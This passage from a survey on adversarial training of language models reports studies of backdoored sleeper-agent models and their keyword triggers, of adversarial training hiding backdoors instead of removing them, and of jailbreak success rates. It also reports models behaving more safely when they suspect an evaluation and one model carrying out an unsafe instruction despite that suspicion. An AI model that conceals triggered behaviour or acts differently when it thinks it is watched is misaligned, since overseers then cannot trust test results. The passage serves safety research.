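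More data would not help here, unlike in the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, because no classifier can be both robust and 99% accurate. In experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but it became a disadvantage as the data grew. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives the same explanation in general terms, which is that a model loses accuracy when training stops it from using shortcuts that work only in familiar conditions.

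The loss of general ability has often been small in language models. Bianchi and colleagues found none. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct against attacks on its internal states. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while ordinary refusal training left it at 63.9%. The increases in over-refusal that Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues measured were much larger than these losses.

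### When longer training makes a model less robust

Adversarial training can also make a model less robust if it continues for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, this error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. In ordinary training, by contrast, large networks often keep improving on test data even after they fit the training data perfectly.

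The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means testing the network regularly on held-out images and keeping the best version. With this change, the method of Mądry and colleagues performed about as well as nearly all the newer algorithms. Its error rate was 43.2%, compared with a published rate of 43.4% for TRADES, one of the newer algorithms. Other remedies, such as penalties on large parameters, worked no better on their own.

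A large network doesn't necessarily overfit in this way. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, under certain conditions, it can fit its training attacks almost perfectly and still resist new ones well, though some gap remains.

It is unclear how much robust overfitting affects large language models. Rice and colleagues trained for more than 150 passes through the data, while Bianchi and colleagues used four, so fine-tuning may stop before the problem appears. A developer can check by testing several versions of the model saved during training against held-out attacks.

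### Known attacks make poor tests

Once a developer adds an attack to the training data, the model's resistance to it no longer measures resistance to new attacks. Suppose that a share $c$ of the test attacks use techniques from the training data. The measured attack success rate per attempt is then

$$A=c\,a_{\text{known}}+(1-c)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If 90% of the attacks in a test use known techniques that succeed 1% of the time, and the other 10% use new techniques that succeed 40% of the time, the measured attack success rate is 4.9%. If the developer then trains on the new attacks from this test, the measured rate may fall to 1%, even though techniques that weren't in the training data or the test still succeed 40% of the time.

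A random split would put variants of the same attack in both the training and test sets, so the developer should assign each technique to one set before generating variants. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied a similar rule to images in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They removed two of 20 kinds of attack from their test because they were too similar to the attacks used in training. Against the other 18, most of the versions saved during standard adversarial training were less robust than the original network. A test on attacks like those used in training would probably not have shown this.

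A developer can also spoil a test by using it to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, the lowest measured failure rate will average about 5%, by luck alone. The reported failure rate should therefore come from attacks that nobody has used to make a decision.

The final set also has to be large. If a model resists all $n$ independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 attacks. The evaluation should include adaptive attacks and harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

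### Sleeper agents

Even a carefully separated test can miss a behaviour that appears only under conditions nobody thought to test. A backdoor, also called a trojan, makes a model behave in a particular way when its prompt contains a trigger and normally otherwise. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models, including one that made the model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

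According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Adversarial training can hide a backdoor without removing it. Suppose a model misbehaves on 98% of prompts with the true trigger and on 10% of prompts with a lookalike. Red-teamers find only the lookalikes, and the developer trains on them. The model can reach zero loss on these examples either by dropping the behaviour or by restricting it to the true trigger. In both cases, the red team's success rate falls from 10% to zero. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can distinguish the two cases by testing the true trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the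 trigger cannot.

The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues tests whether safety training can remove a hidden behaviour once a model has one. Because they planted the behaviour, the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces sleeper agents, and how often such behaviours arise by themselves remains an open question. A deliberately trained behaviour may also be unusually hard to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues study planted backdoors because an attacker could create one by tampering with training data, and because a known backdoor gives researchers a concrete fault to repair. If a repair method fails when researchers know the fault is there, a developer has little reason to trust it with unknown faults.

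### Reaching failures without finding the prompt

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's internal states, which avoids the search for a trigger. Xhonneux and colleagues shifted the embeddings at the model's input, while this method shifts the states in later layers. Casper and colleagues divided the network into a first part $f$, which turns the input into an internal state, and a second part $g$, which turns that state into an output:

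$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The attack $\delta_i$ is a limited shift of the model's internal state for input $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the desired output. A backdoor trigger works by changing the model's internal state. If the attack shifts the state of an ordinary prompt in a similar direction, training can weaken the backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) notes that the method can therefore address failures that have no example in the training data.

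Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each a keyword that produced a nonsense string, then fine-tuned the model on desirable examples without the keywords. Latent attacks removed the trojans better than embedding attacks on one dataset but worse on another. With some settings and stopping times, latent attacks, embedding attacks and random shifts all strengthened the trojans. The researchers compare this strengthening with the result in *Sleeper Agents*.

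Sheshadri and colleagues designed their attack to make harmful answers more likely, and trained the model to prefer harmless answers despite the attack. They tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, each a keyword that made the model give harmful answers. For the main comparison, they fine-tuned the models without using the keywords.

The table shows the average score from a reward model when the prompt contained the keyword. Higher scores mean safer answers.

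| Keyword | Before | DPO | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, but adding latent attacks helped there too. The attacks did not remove the backdoor completely. After the same training, the four models in the table scored about 4 without the keyword, so the keyword still made their answers somewhat worse.

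Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their suggestion that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and triggers that were fixed keywords. They also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was, so they could aim the attack at harmful answers, which a developer who didn't know what to look for couldn't do.

The method also helped against jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training, and 6.8% when that training also included embedding and latent attacks. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

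### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

A test can act as a trigger if a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Adversarial training might encourage this, because collected attacks often look contrived. A model could learn to be careful with contrived prompts, just as it can learn to refuse prompts that contain certain words.

Some models recognise tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have thought the newer model was less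 aware of tests.

Suspecting a test can also change what a model does. The same paper describes an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) manipulated models' internal states to alter their awareness of tests. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

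No single measurement seems to capture this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found at least three weakly related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between different awareness tests was statistically significant. A model that shows no awareness on one test may therefore show it on another.

*SayDo* (2026) compared how safely models acted when they did and did not suspect a test, using simulated robot control and related text tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion. But suspicion did not reliably lead to safe behaviour. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then carried out the unsafe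 instruction. The comparison also cannot establish that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because the episodes that look most like tests may also be the most obviously dangerous.

If suspicion did cause the whole difference, its effect on a test result would depend on how often it occurred. A model that suspected a test in a share $q$ of episodes would have a measured unsafe rate of

$$u=0.24\,q+0.39\,(1-q)$$

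With $q=0.19$, the measured rate would be about 36%, close to the 39% expected without suspicion. If the model suspected every test, the rate would be 24%, and the developer would seriously underestimate the danger in real use.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted safely in 61% of the hazardous episodes in which it showed no suspicion of being tested, so its good behaviour was not limited to suspected tests. To find out whether adversarial training widens the gap between suspected tests and other episodes, researchers could train the same model with and without collected attacks, then compare both versions on contrived prompts and on realistic tasks with equally harmful goals. If the training improved behaviour only on the contrived prompts, the model would have learned to recognise tests.
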